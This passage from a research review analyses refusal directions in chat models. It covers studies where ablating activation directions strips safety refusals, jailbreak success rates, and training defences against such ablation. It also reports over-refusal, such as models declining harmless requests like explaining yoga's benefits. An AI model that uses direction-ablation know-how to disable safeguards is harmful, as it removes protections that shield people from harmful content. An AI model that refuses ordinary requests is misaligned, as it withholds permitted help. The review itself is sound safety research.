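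Post-training can also make answers worse. Laubrock asked models whether people or AI systems had written various German texts. Probes on the models' activations separated the two groups well, as did classifiers that only counted words. The models' answers did not separate them well, and post-training reduced their average sensitivity by a further 0.34 on the $d'$ scale. Since word counts are enough for this task, a successful probe may only show that the activations preserve features of the text. *From Leniency to Suspicion* (2026) reports a similar change in how a model uses information. At every training stage, a probe could read the occupation of a person making a claim with nearly 100% accuracy, but the effect of that occupation on the model's truth judgments reversed during SFT.

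Calling a readable signal a belief requires more evidence. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) proposes that a belief representation should be accurate, coherent with other representations, uniform across topics, and used by the model. The probe for logic puzzles accurately ranks one kind of problem, but Bottman and Oblomkov didn't test whether the same direction represents truth on other topics or whether the collapsed model uses it. *Are language models rational?* (2024) adds the conceptual requirement that a belief must have truth as its standard of correctness, so that a false belief is defective. A state can represent something about the world without meeting this requirement.

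Other definitions of belief rely only on the model's behaviour. In *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024), a model believes a claim if, when asked directly, it consistently asserts that claim or others that fit with it. By this standard, a model that always says Remain won the referendum believes it, regardless of what a probe finds. A model that gives wrong answers in free text but prefers the correct ones in multiple choice, as in *Knowingly Wrong*, has no settled belief under this definition.

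This deflationary view is enough to study what post-training changes. If the information survives but the answers stop following it, training has left at least part of the representation in place, whether or not it counts as a belief. To say that the model withholds the truth, researchers would also need to show that the surviving information helps to produce the false answer. A model that says "derivable" to every puzzle may not use the correct verdict, while a shop assistant that mentions only a product's good features must use information about the product to select them. Ablating the truth representation could distinguish these cases, because it should change the false answers, making them less selective, only if they depend on it.

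## The refusal direction before and after post-training

Du and colleagues found that the base model's truth direction still worked after post-training, but that the base and post-trained models had dissimilar refusal directions. The paper concludes that the refusal direction has "limited forward transferability". The detailed results, which build on an earlier finding about chat models, are more mixed than that phrase suggests.

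### One direction in 13 chat models

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They recorded each model's activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, at the formatting tokens between the user's message and the reply. At each layer and token, they subtracted the mean harmless activation from the mean harmful one to get a candidate direction. They chose the candidate whose removal most reduced the probability of a typical refusal opening, such as the token "I" in Llama 3. Adding it also had to make that opening likely on harmless prompts, and removing it had to leave the model's predictions on harmless prompts almost unchanged.

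Normally, the models refused nearly all of 100 new harmful requests. When the refusal direction was removed at every layer and token position, they refused far fewer and gave unsafe answers. Adding the direction at a single layer made them refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous.

Removing the refusal direction had small side effects. Most scores on general knowledge and arithmetic stayed within the margin of error, but accuracy on TruthfulQA fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points in the largest model of each family. Some TruthfulQA questions concern conspiracy theories and stereotypes, which are close to topics that models refuse to discuss.

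Models could also sometimes refuse without the direction. With it removed, three Llama-2 models complied with 61% to 80% of harmful requests when they had no system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), but with only 4% to 23% when they had Llama-2's default system prompt, which includes safety guidelines. Arditi and colleagues called their result an existence proof and said the direction's meaning remains unclear, since it could represent harm or danger instead of refusal.

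### More than one direction

According to *Minionese* (2026), Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) later found multi-dimensional cones of directions that control refusal in the same model. Any mixture of a cone's basic directions with positive weights is also in the cone, so infinitely many directions can control refusal. Two of them can have a low cosine similarity and still both control refusal. A low cosine similarity between a base model's refusal direction and a post-trained model's is therefore weak evidence that the two models refuse by different mechanisms.

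The number of refusal directions also depends on training. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) describes models trained to keep several. In each of three models, adding any one of four to six directions could reduce compliance with harmless requests to below 80%, and two or three of those directions could each reduce it to below 10%.

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, asked whether a model has different directions for different reasons to refuse. They computed 11 directions in each of three chat models, using categories such as hate speech, professional advice, incomplete questions and requests that treat the model as a person. In Gemma-2-9B, cosines between the directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were nearly perpendicular. The safety-related directions were more similar to each other than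 to the directions for incomplete or impossible requests. Some of the similarity between directions comes from the study's design, because ten of the 11 were computed using the same pool of harmless prompts for comparison.

Adding any of the 11 directions made the models refuse more prompts, both harmful and harmless, and the choice of direction mainly affected the style of the refusal. Joad and colleagues therefore describe the directions as a single control knob. But at the strengths in their main results, most directions made the models refuse over 90% of all prompts, which makes differences between the directions hard to detect.

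Joad and colleagues report that removing the main safety direction ended most safety refusals, but that the models still refused about 30% to 50% of the requests that called for refusal on other grounds. When they computed a direction from a mixture of all 11 categories, removing it reversed 70% to 87% of refusals on harmful prompts. A version of the original finding therefore survives, since a single direction can control most refusals if it is computed from a broad enough sample. In the same test, however, removing the main safety direction reversed only 2% to 14% of refusals, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's report that removing it ended most safety refusals.

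### Transfer between three versions of Llama

Du and colleagues followed the method of Arditi and colleagues to find a direction in the base, SFT and instruct versions of Llama-3.1-8B. They removed directions from the activations on 100 harmful prompts and added them on 100 harmless ones. The table shows the percentage of prompts each model refused:

| Model | Direction | Harmful prompts, direction removed | Harmless prompts, direction added |
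|---|---|---|---|
| Base | None (no change) | 21% | 1% |
| Base | Own | 17% | 59% |
| SFT | None (no change) | 99% | 1% |
| SFT | Own | 79% | 100% |
| SFT | Base model's | 99% | 85% |
| Instruct | None (no change) | 98% | 0% |
| Instruct | Own | 1% | 100% |
| Instruct | SFT model's | 36% | 98% |
| Instruct | Base model's | 95% | 8% |

The instruct model behaves much as the single-direction account predicts. It normally refuses 98% of harmful prompts, but only 1% when its own refusal direction is removed. Removing the SFT model's direction instead lowers the refusal rate to 36%, and removing the base model's direction lowers it only to 95%.

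The base model's refusal direction transfers much better to the SFT model than to the instruct model. Adding it makes the SFT model refuse 85% of harmless prompts, more than the 59% in the base model itself, but makes the instruct model refuse only 8%. "Limited forward transferability" is therefore a fair description of the instruct model but not of the SFT model.

The removal tests are weak evidence about transfer, because removing the base direction has little effect even in the base model, where refusals fall only from 21% to 17%. Adding the direction is a better test, because it does cause refusals in the base model. The 8% figure for the instruct model therefore indicates a real difference between the models, though perhaps only in how strongly the direction must be added to cause a refusal.

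Simple geometry shows how a vector can cause refusals when added and yet prevent none when removed. Suppose a model refuses whenever its activation lies far enough along its own refusal direction. Let a borrowed vector have length $m$ and a cosine of $c$ with that direction. Then

$$\text{shift from adding} = c\,m, \qquad \text{share lost by removal} = c^2$$

The second formula assumes that the activation contains nothing else along the borrowed vector. With $m = 10$ and $c = 0.2$, adding the vector raises the refusal component by 2, but removing its direction reduces that component by only 4%. If the component starts at 0 for harmless prompts and 10 for harmful ones, adding the vector brings harmless prompts to 2, and removing its direction leaves harmful prompts at 9.6. A model that refuses above 1 would then refuse the harmless prompts, but a model that refuses above 6 would not. Both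 models would still refuse the harmful prompts after the removal.

These invented numbers reproduce the pattern for the base direction in both post-trained models. They also match Du and colleagues' suggestion that the 85% arises because the SFT model is more prone to refuse, a tendency that DPO reduced in the instruct model. But the SFT model, Tülu 3, also had different training data, which could explain the difference instead. Repeating the test on the DPO version of Tülu 3 would better isolate the effect of preference optimisation.

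The SFT model still refuses 79% of harmful prompts after its own refusal direction is removed, which the geometric example doesn't explain. Removing that same direction from the instruct model prevents most refusals, so the direction is effective. The SFT model must have some other way to refuse, perhaps a second direction.

The comparison between models is also less even than the one for truth. Du and colleagues took all three refusal directions from layer 11, but they used the fourth-from-last token for the base model, the second-from-last for the SFT model and the last for the instruct model. The base model also received a plain "User" and "Assistant" prompt, while the others used their chat formats. These differences could lower the cosines between the directions, but they are unlikely to be the only cause. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) found that the refusal directions after three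 training methods differed from the base model's and from one another.

Gemma-2-9B supports Du and colleagues' conclusion, but the much smaller Qwen-1.5-0.5B supports it only partly, although they report that both model pairs confirm it. In Gemma, removing the instruct model's own direction lowers refusals of harmful prompts from 98% to 0%, while removing the base model's direction leaves them at 87%. In Qwen, removing the base direction lowers refusals from 85% to 13%, nearly as far as removing the instruct model's own direction (4%). Adding the base direction to Qwen is less effective, making it refuse 27% of harmless prompts, compared with 68% for its own direction. The base direction therefore transfers well in one of the three model families when it is removed, and in one of the two post-trained Llama models when it is added.

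### What counts as a refusal

Du and colleagues count a reply as a refusal if it opens with a listed phrase, such as "I'm sorry", "I cannot", "I am not" or "I don't". They would therefore count "I don't have a favourite colour, but many people like blue" as a refusal, as well as a reply that opens with an apology and then provides the harmful content.

Arditi and colleagues used a similar list but searched the whole reply, and they give examples of both kinds of error. With its refusal direction removed, Qwen 72B wrote that it could not help with an illegal request, then gave an outline anyway. Llama-3-70B, asked to prove that the Earth is flat, replied that it is round, which involved no refusal phrase and nothing harmful. The researchers therefore also used a separate model to judge whether each reply was harmful.

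Du and colleagues' refusal tables contain only the keyword score, which makes two of the more surprising results harder to interpret. The SFT model's score of 85% means that 85 replies opened with a listed phrase, but some of these might express confusion or inability rather than refusal. Some of the 79% still counted as refusals after removal of the SFT model's own direction might apologise and then comply. Reading the replies, or having a judge model score them, would settle both questions.

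Replies that both refuse and answer can be common after post-training. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) tested vision-language models on questions that the image couldn't answer. Post-training greatly increased refusals, but in one model up to 33% of replies did both. Excluding these mixed replies didn't change the study's main conclusions about post-training, so they don't necessarily invalidate a large difference in refusal rates.

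The method for choosing a direction before the test relies on the probability of a refusal's first token, so it could favour a direction that only controls the word "I". Arditi and colleagues reduced this risk by excluding directions from the last fifth of the layers, which are closest to the output.

### Refusal in base models

The Llama base model's 21% refusal rate is not unusual. *Base LLMs Refuse Too* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) found that three base models refused 48% of harmful requests on average, compared with 90% for their chat versions. Both groups refused about 3% of harmless requests. Models therefore learn to refuse some harmful requests before post-training.

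They also tested backward transfer, using the chat model's refusal direction in the base model. In Qwen-1.5-0.5B and Gemma-2-9B, adding the direction increased refusals and removing it reduced them. They concluded that post-training had strengthened a mechanism that already existed in these two base models. The result was less clear for LLaMA 1 7B, where adding the direction could still induce refusals but removing it made little difference.

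One possible reason is the date of the training data. Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 were trained after ChatGPT's release, so their pretraining text may include ChatGPT's refusals, while LLaMA 1's data is older. But LLaMA 1 is also less capable, and three models are too few to separate the effect of the data from that of capability.

Contamination from ChatGPT can't explain all refusals in base models. Pythia 12B, whose pretraining data also predates ChatGPT, refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt only labelled the speakers as user and assistant. It refused 100% when the prompt first described a helpful and polite assistant, although many of these replies claimed incompetence. A base model's refusal rate therefore depends heavily on how the prompt describes the speaker. Many replies that the keyword score counts as non-refusals are not compliance, because a weak base model may just repeat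 the request or write nonsense.

Low refusal rates also make a base model's refusal direction harder to find. A chat model refuses nearly every harmful prompt, so the difference in means between harmful and harmless prompts includes whatever causes the model to refuse. When a base model refuses only 21% of harmful prompts, the difference in means will mostly reflect the prompts' topics, even if the model has a refusal direction of its own. Du and colleagues don't mention selecting prompts by whether the base model refused them. A better estimate would compare harmful prompts that the base model refuses with similar ones that it answers.

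This could explain why Gemma's refusal direction transfers from the chat model to the base model but hardly transfers the other way. The chat model's direction may be a good estimate of a mechanism that both models share, while the base model's direction is a poor one. If so, the asymmetry comes more from how researchers find the direction than from how post-training changed it.

### The stage at which a working direction appears

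Models with public checkpoints from every stage allow a more direct test, because each checkpoint is trained from the previous one. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) compared five checkpoints of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2: the base model, the versions after SFT, DPO and a first round of RLVR, and the final instruct model. At each checkpoint, Labunets computed the difference in means at every layer and measured how much removing it reduced refusals on 60 harmful prompts.

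The base model rarely refused, and removing the refusal direction changed almost nothing. From SFT onwards, the models refused nearly all prompts, and removing the direction lowered their refusal rate. The reduction was much larger in the DPO, RLVR and instruct models than in the SFT model, even though all four models' directions were closely aligned. Labunets cautions that the stages differ in data and training history as well as in method, so the comparison doesn't show which of these strengthened the effect.

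The OLMo base model could still have had a refusal direction, because removal can't prevent many refusals in a model that hardly refuses. In the Llama base model, removal also had almost no effect, but adding the direction raised refusals of harmless prompts from 1% to 59%. Adding a direction to the OLMo base model would be a better test of whether it can already refuse.

Like the Tülu 3 SFT model, the OLMo SFT model refuses almost every harmful prompt but depends less on its refusal direction than later or more fully trained models do. Labunets identified refusals with a judge model instead of a keyword list, so keyword matching can't explain the weaker effect in OLMo. SFT seems to be enough to produce refusals and a direction that partly controls them, while the strong dependence on that direction develops later. Labunets links this dependence to how often the refusals in the training data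 begin with the same words.

Models that refuse at similar rates after SFT can also differ in ways that began in pretraining. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compared six versions of a model that differed only in the last part of their pretraining data. After SFT, the versions refused harmful requests at similar rates, but their refusal rates diverged after further training with the same DPO recipe. The version labelled "safety" refused most consistently.

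## How the training recipe shapes refusal

Removing a single direction stops most refusals in many chat models, even though harmful requests vary widely in topic and wording. Labunets attributes this to the training data, where the refusals that developers pair with these requests tend to begin in the same few ways, such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". If this is right, the single refusal direction is partly a product of how people write safety data, and a different training recipe should produce a different mechanism.

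### How a shared opening produces a shared direction

In SFT, the loss on the first token $r$ of a refusal is $-\log p_r$, where $p_r$ is the probability the model gives that token. Let $h$ be the last activation before the unembedding, and $w_k$ the row of the unembedding that scores token $k$. The token's logit $z_k$ is then $w_k \cdot h$ plus a constant, and the loss is

$$\ell = -z_r + \log\sum_k e^{z_k}$$

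The derivative of the loss with respect to $z_k$ is $p_k$, minus 1 if $k$ is the refusal token. Each logit changes with $h$ at the rate $w_k$, so the gradient on the activation is

$$\nabla_h \ell = \sum_k p_k w_k - w_r$$

Training moves against the gradient, so it pushes $h$ towards $w_r$ and away from the average of all the token vectors weighted by their current probabilities. The request enters this formula only through those probabilities, since $w_r$ is the same for every request whose refusal opens with $r$.

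Suppose a model has three tokens, "I", "Sorry" and "Sure", with the vectors (2, 0), (0, 2) and (−1, −1). After each of two harmful requests, it gives "Sure" a probability of 0.8 and the other tokens 0.1 each, so the probability-weighted average of the vectors is (−0.6, −0.6). If both refusals in the training data begin with "I", training pushes both activations along (2, 0) − (−0.6, −0.6) = (2.6, 0.6). If the second refusal begins with "Sorry" instead, training pushes that request's activation along (0, 2) − (−0.6, −0.6) = (0.6, 2.6).

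Real training changes the weights, which in turn changes the activations. For a small step with learning rate $\eta$, the activation changes by about $-\eta J J^\top \nabla_h \ell$, where $J$ contains the derivatives of the activation with respect to every weight. The factor $J J^\top$ can turn this change away from the direction of $-\nabla_h \ell$, so Labunets measured how activations actually moved in the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 instruct model. For each prompt, Labunets took one small training step, recorded the change in activations, and restored the weights.

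Steps towards the model's own refusals moved the activations along the refusal direction, while steps towards compliant answers or random English words moved them the opposite way. At layer 7, the main axis of these movements had an average absolute cosine of 0.56 with the refusal direction, which is far above chance but means that only 31% of its squared length lies along that direction. The remaining variation matched less well. At layer 15, movements towards refusals overlapped with the variation in refusal activations more than the controls did, but at layer 7 the overlap depended more on the set of prompts than on whether the text was a refusal.

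Because these steps also started from the finished model, they show only that further refusal training would push along a direction the model already has, not that the original training created that direction in this way.

### Stable rank

To measure how concentrated such pushes are, Labunets uses stable rank. The vectors form the rows of a matrix $M$, whose singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$ measure how far the rows extend along a series of perpendicular directions. Stable rank is then

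$$\text{sr}(M) = \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_1^2}$$

The stable rank is 1 if all rows are parallel, and $k$ if they extend equally along $k$ directions. In the invented example, two refusals that begin with "I" give two identical rows and a stable rank of 1. If one refusal begins with "I" and the other with "Sorry", the singular values are 3.2 and 2, so the stable rank is (10.24 + 4)/10.24, or 1.39.

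A lemma gives the stable rank of the training targets themselves. Each of $N$ refusals becomes a row with a 1 in the column of its first token and 0 everywhere else. The squared singular values of this matrix are simply the number of times each token occurs, and they add up to $N$, so

$$\text{sr} = \frac{N}{\text{count of the most common first token}}$$

If 80 refusals all begin with the same token, the stable rank is 80/80 = 1. If they are spread evenly over 16 tokens, each token occurs five times and the stable rank is 80/5 = 16. An uneven spread over the same number of tokens lowers the stable rank. If "I" opens 40 refusals and 15 other tokens share the remaining 40, it is 80/40 = 2.

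The gradients are more concentrated than the targets because every update also reduces the probability of the model's currently most likely outputs. This shared effect is why the two openings in the example give a stable rank of 1.39 instead of 2. In experiments on OLMo, Labunets paired the same 80 harmful prompts with refusals from pools of 1 to 16 openings. As the pool grew, the stable rank of the last layer's gradients rose at first and then levelled off. At layer 7, where removing the refusal direction works well, the gradients had about twice the stable rank of those at layer 15 for every pool.

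The evidence that greater variety at the output reaches the middle of the network is the measurement, since no theorem guarantees it. Labunets proves that multiplying by a fixed invertible matrix changes stable rank by at most a factor of $\kappa^2$, where $\kappa$ is the matrix's largest singular value divided by its smallest. But a map fitted between the two layers had a $\kappa$ of about 15, so this kind of bound would allow stable rank to change by a factor of more than 200.

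### Forty chemistry prompts

Labunets then tested whether varied openings make refusal harder to remove, using 40 harmless chemistry prompts that the instruct model normally answered. Separate copies of the model were trained to refuse these prompts with 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different first tokens, spread as evenly as possible across the refusals. Because 40 isn't divisible by 16, the most common token in the 16-token version occurs three times, so the stable rank of that version's targets is at most 40/3, or about 13.3.

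To compare the copies fairly, Labunets used each one's first checkpoint that refused at least 60% of the prompts. With more openings, the refusal activations had a higher stable rank, and removing the difference in means reduced refusals by less. During training, the largest reduction was 55 percentage points with 8 openings and 37.5 with 16, a gap of seven refusals on 40 prompts.

The vulnerability was also brief, peaking when the model first reached its maximum refusal rate and then declining. The result therefore depends on the number of training steps as well as the wording. All copies started from a model that already had a refusal direction, which the new refusals could have reused. The experiment covers one small model, and the derivation covers only SFT, not DPO or RLVR.

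Part of the rise in stable rank may follow directly from the design. Labunets measured the activation from which the model produces its first word. If refusals begin in 16 ways, this activation has to differ between them, even if a single earlier signal determines whether the model refuses. The smaller effect of removing one direction is better evidence that the mechanism itself changed, because it shows in the model's replies and not only in this activation. Still, an attacker could remove several directions, and Labunets didn't test that.

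### What the refusal says

The wording of refusals also affects which requests a model refuses. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, divided each refusal into a statement, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and a rationale that explains what is wrong with the request. They fine-tuned base models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful requests, and varied only the form of the refusals. They then tested the models on harmful requests and on harmless ones that resemble them. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

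| Refusals in the training data | Harmful requests answered (AdvBench, MaliciousInstruct) | Harmless look-alikes answered (XSTest, OKTest) |
|---|---|---|
| Statement, then rationale | 2%, 2% | 39%, 41% |
| Statement in the middle | 3%, 3% | 58%, 52% |
| Statement at the end | 2%, 4% | 60%, 54% |
| Statement only | 3%, 2% | 48%, 44% |
| Rationale only | 2%, 6% | 71%, 60% |
| Rationale that names the requested act | 4%, 5% | 80%, 72% |

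The model trained on statements followed by rationales refused to explain how to blow up a balloon, because doing so might cause harm. The model trained on rationales alone gave instructions for the balloon but still warned against blowing up a house.

Moving the same statement from the beginning of the refusal to the end raised the share of XSTest prompts answered from 39% to 60%. This fits the idea that the opening matters more than the rest of the refusal. With a fixed opening, the model can learn to respond to alarming words with "I'm sorry" without working out what the user is asking, which it must do to write a rationale that names the act. When a rationale came after the usual opening, the model answered even fewer harmless requests than with the statement alone.

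Along with the gain came a small rise in the share of harmful requests answered on MaliciousInstruct, from 2% to 6% with rationales only, and from 0% to 6% in Mistral-7B. On four sets of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, the rationale-only models did about as well as those trained on statements and rationales.

A model may refuse by explaining the danger without ever writing "I cannot". Keyword lists would miss such refusals, and choosing a refusal direction by its effect on a typical refusal opening would work poorly.

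### Three training methods on three base models

The training method could matter as well as the text. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* compared three methods on Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B: ordinary SFT, SFT on responses that begin with reasoning about whether the request is safe, and ORPO. ORPO trains the model to imitate the preferred response, with an added term that raises that response's odds relative to the rejected one. Unlike DPO, it needs no reference model.

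| Base model | Training | Successful jailbreaks (WildJailbreak) | Harmless prompts refused (XSTest) | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 55.5% | 6.0% | – |
| | SFT | 47.8% | 59.6% | 35.5% |
| | SFT on reasoning | 45.3% | 42.8% | 31.5% |
| | ORPO | 21.8% | 34.4% | 28.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | None | 59.1% | 0.4% | – |
| | SFT | 44.2% | 36.0% | 52.5–53.5% |
| | SFT on reasoning | 38.6% | 0.8% | 41.0–43.0% |
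| | ORPO | 3.4% | 31.6% | 45.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 51.2% | 17.2% | – |
| | SFT | 35.3% | 62.4% | 55.5–59.0% |
| | SFT on reasoning | 36.6% | 24.0% | 64.5% |
| | ORPO | 18.8% | 32.0% | 49.5–57.0% |

ORPO gave the best protection against jailbreaks in every model, and SFT caused the most over-refusal. The MMLU scores are much less reliable. They come from 200 multiple-choice questions, on which guessing scores 25%, and the ranges show how much one model's score varied between runs without steering. The table has no scores for the base models, so it can't show how much each method reduced the models' ability.

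The training data differed as well as the objective, although the paper presents this as a comparison in which only the objective varies. Both kinds of SFT used 16,000 ordinary instructions and 4,000 prompts from BeaverTails, a safety dataset. ORPO needs pairs of responses, so the researchers built a set of 11,179 prompts for it by matching the safety prompts with the original BeaverTails data. If these are all safety prompts, as the description suggests, the ORPO models were trained far more on refusing and not at all on ordinary tasks. That alone could explain both their resistance to jailbreaks and some of their lower MMLU scores.

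The comparison between the two kinds of SFT is cleaner, since they share their prompts. In all three base models, the refusal directions after ordinary SFT and ORPO resembled each other more than either resembled the direction after SFT on reasoning. In Gemma's late layers, the cosine between the ordinary SFT and ORPO directions fell slowly from 0.8 to 0.72. Labunets' account suggests a partial explanation. After training on reasoning, Gemma begins its reply to both harmful and harmless requests with the same start-of-reasoning marker. The first token then carries no information about whether the model will refuse, so there is less need to encode the decision at the end of the prompt. The explanation is only partial because the Llama model trained on reasoning often refuses direct harmful requests without writing out any reasoning first.

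### Where the causal weight sits

The researchers also patched individual attention heads and MLPs to find the ones that refusal depends on. Each patch replaced a component's output on a harmful prompt with its output on a harmless one, and the score measured how far this shifted the model's preference from a refusal to a compliant opening. A score of 1 means the patch shifted the preference all the way to its value on the harmless prompt, and 0 means it had no effect. A negative score means the component normally works against refusal.

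The base model influences where refusal is located in the network at least as much as the training method does. In Llama, the strongest component after SFT was an attention head in layer 30, with a score of −0.33. After SFT on reasoning, it was the MLP in layer 31, with a score of 0.90. ORPO spread the effect over several MLPs. In Gemma, all the patched components had similar scores after either SFT or ORPO, between 0.24 and 0.47, and a few MLPs dominated only after SFT on reasoning. In Qwen, MLPs dominated under all three methods.

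Some of these rankings are also unstable. When the researchers resampled the prompts, the new rankings of Gemma's components correlated with the original at an average of only 0.39 after ORPO and 0.45 after SFT, compared with 0.93 after SFT on reasoning. Such instability is expected if many components have nearly equal effects, but it means their order carries little information.

The layers with the largest patching effects weren't the best place to intervene either. In the Gemma model trained on reasoning, steering towards refusal at those layers lowered successful jailbreaks from 38.0% to 32.8%. Steering at earlier layers, where the refusal direction was longest relative to the activations, lowered them from 36.0% to 17.2%. Each figure comes from a single run on 250 prompts.

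The paper derives a "trilemma" from these results, involving three desirable properties: refusal does not depend on a few components, steering towards safety leaves other abilities intact, and small local edits are enough to correct the model's safety behaviour. None of the nine trained models had all three.

That is a fair description of nine models, but it doesn't show that the properties conflict. The argument also uses criteria other than the three properties. ORPO's stated weakness is over-refusal, and that of SFT on reasoning is the compute needed to generate the reasoning. In the Gemma ORPO model, steering away from refusal reduced over-refusal from 31.6% to 20.4%, while MMLU stayed at 45.0% and successful jailbreaks rose only from 3.2% to 4.0%. That looks like reasonably good separation between safety and ability. In the Llama SFT model, by contrast, even mild steering cut MMLU from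 35.5% to 16.5%.

### The last text before post-training

The training that shapes refusal begins before post-training. *Similar Models Learn Differently* studies six copies of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model that had been pretrained on 49 billion tokens. Each copy was trained on another 500 million tokens of one kind of text: ordinary web text, filtered web text, discussion of norms for AI, safety text, mathematics or synthetic educational text. The safety text consisted mostly of harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers and critiques of them. All six then went through the same SFT, which taught them to refuse, and the same DPO on 60,000 pairs chosen for general helpfulness.

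The DPO stage removed many refusals because its preference pairs didn't reward them. Averaged over three sets of harmful requests, the web-text model refused 89.5% after SFT, and its refusal rate fell by 32.2 points during DPO. The safety-text model's rate fell by only 24.0 points, from 88.2%, so it refused more after DPO despite starting slightly lower. ORPO on safety pairs, by contrast, made models refuse more, so the content of the pairs matters at least as much as whether training uses preferences.

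The researchers measured the divergence across all six copies with an F statistic, which compares the variation between copies with the variation between repeated runs of the same copy. It rose from 3.3 after SFT to 16.4 after DPO, so the gap clearly widened during DPO. The copies weren't quite interchangeable even after SFT, because with six copies and three runs each, an F that high would arise by chance only about 4% of the time. The claim that they matched at that stage rests on pairwise tests against the safety-text model. None reached significance, but with three runs per copy, such tests could easily miss a small difference.

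The order of the texts mattered too. The table shows how many points of refusal models lost during DPO on the two test sets that barely overlap with the safety text:

| Text before SFT | AdvBench | XSTest (harmful prompts) |
|---|---|---|
| No extra text | 21.6 | 55.0 |
| Web text | 11.7 | 51.9 |
| Safety text | 8.4 | 35.7 |
| Safety text, then filtered web text | 12.7 | 50.7 |
| Filtered web text, then safety text | 2.6 | 34.8 |

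The last two models were trained on the same material in different orders, and the safety text protected refusal only when it came last. The normative text contained more explicit refusal language than the safety text but protected refusal much less, so the effect doesn't seem to come from memorised phrases.

Reinforcement learning produced the same difference. After GRPO training to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, the web-text and safety-text models both solved about 59% of new problems, but refusal fell by 16.9 points in the web-text model and 6.1 points in the safety-text model. The pattern also appeared in a second model family, Pythia.

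The safety text preserved a general readiness to refuse. The safety-text model also refused more harmless requests, and the two models' responses differed at most weakly in harmfulness, as rated by a classifier. The effect nearly vanished in models that had been pretrained for longer. When the researchers added the same 500 million tokens after 504 billion tokens of pretraining, the protection fell from 9.1 to 3.0 points, with a standard deviation of 4.5 between runs. After 4 trillion tokens, which is closer to normal practice, it was about 0.5 points.

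The researchers didn't find the cause inside the model. In a comparison of one run each, DPO changed the weights of the web-text and safety-text models by almost the same amount, about 0.17%, and projecting activations onto a refusal direction didn't clearly separate the two. DPO's own measure of success, the preference score, can also barely reflect an obvious change in behaviour. After training, both models gave the preferred response the advantage in only about half of the held-out pairs, even though their refusal rates had fallen by 24 to 32 points.

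### Training for several refusal directions

Instead of hoping that varied data will spread refusal out, developers can train for this directly. The method in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* starts from a chat model and works in rounds. Each round finds a direction whose removal stops the model from refusing, and adds it to a list. It then removes every direction on the list from the activations on harmful prompts and trains the model to refuse anyway. If the columns of $Q$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the listed directions, the removal is

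$$h \leftarrow h - QQ^\top h$$

On harmless prompts, the model runs normally, and a penalty keeps its output probabilities close to the original model's. The researchers ran ten rounds on each of five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters.

Averaged over six kinds of jailbreak, attacks succeeded 1.6% of the time against the new method, compared with 2.1% to 11.1% against four other defences. The best of those four trains models to withstand harmful disturbances to their activations, and the difference between it and the new method fell just short of statistical significance. Models using the new method answered 88.5% of harmless requests on average, compared with 70.5% to 77.8% for models using the other defences. Some models still refused more harmless requests than before. On 50 harmless prompts that look harmful, Llama-2-7B's answer rate fell from 72% to 46%, and Gemma-2-9B's fell from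 100% to 76%.

The method also gave the model redundant ways to refuse. In Llama-3-8B, removing all ten directions raised the share of harmful requests answered from 0% to only 1%. This is largely what the training aimed for, since in the last round the model had to refuse with all ten directions removed. In a version that removed only the latest direction in each round, the model also learned several directions that could cause refusals, but removing all ten made it answer 97% of harmful requests. So a model can have many refusal directions and still depend on them as a group.

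The model wrote its own training refusals, and replacing them with another model's refusals weakened the defence. Its own refusals presumably shared its usual openings, so a redundant mechanism probably doesn't require varied wording, although Labunets' experiment suggests that varied wording helps in ordinary SFT.

The nature of the redundancy is less clear. The first five directions were more active on harmful prompts than harmless ones, and no jailbreak suppressed all five completely. The last five were hardly active on any prompt. The model still refused with all ten removed, so something outside them must have been enough to cause refusals. The researchers suggest that later rounds may have produced nonlinear mechanisms, which a search for directions would not detect.

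## Recognising harm, refusing and admitting ignorance

A chat model may reply "I'm sorry, I can't help with that" when someone asks for a neighbour's phone number or for that of a character in a novel. It should refuse the first request because it invades someone's privacy (a safety-based refusal) and the second because no such number exists (a knowledge-based refusal). The same reply can therefore involve up to three things inside the model: a representation of the request as harmful, a signal that the answer is missing, and a decision to decline. Post-training could change any of these without changing the others, and a refusal rate can't show which one changed.

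### Harmfulness and refusal at different tokens

A chat template places a few formatting tokens between the user's message and the model's reply. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compared activations at the last token of the user's message with those at the last of these formatting tokens, in chat versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 with 7 to 8 billion parameters. When they left out the formatting tokens after the message, Llama 3 refused 59% of harmful requests instead of 96%, so much of the decision to refuse seems to form at those tokens.

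To find out what each position encodes, they averaged the activations at each layer for harmful requests that the model refused, and separately for harmless requests that it answered. They then tested harmful requests that the model answered and harmless ones that it refused, scoring each by its activation's cosine similarity to the first average minus its cosine similarity to the second. A harmful request that the model answered should score above 0 if the position encodes harmfulness and below 0 if it encodes refusal. On average, the scores followed harmfulness at the end of the user's message and refusal at the end of the template, although in Llama 2 the refusal pattern appeared only in later layers.

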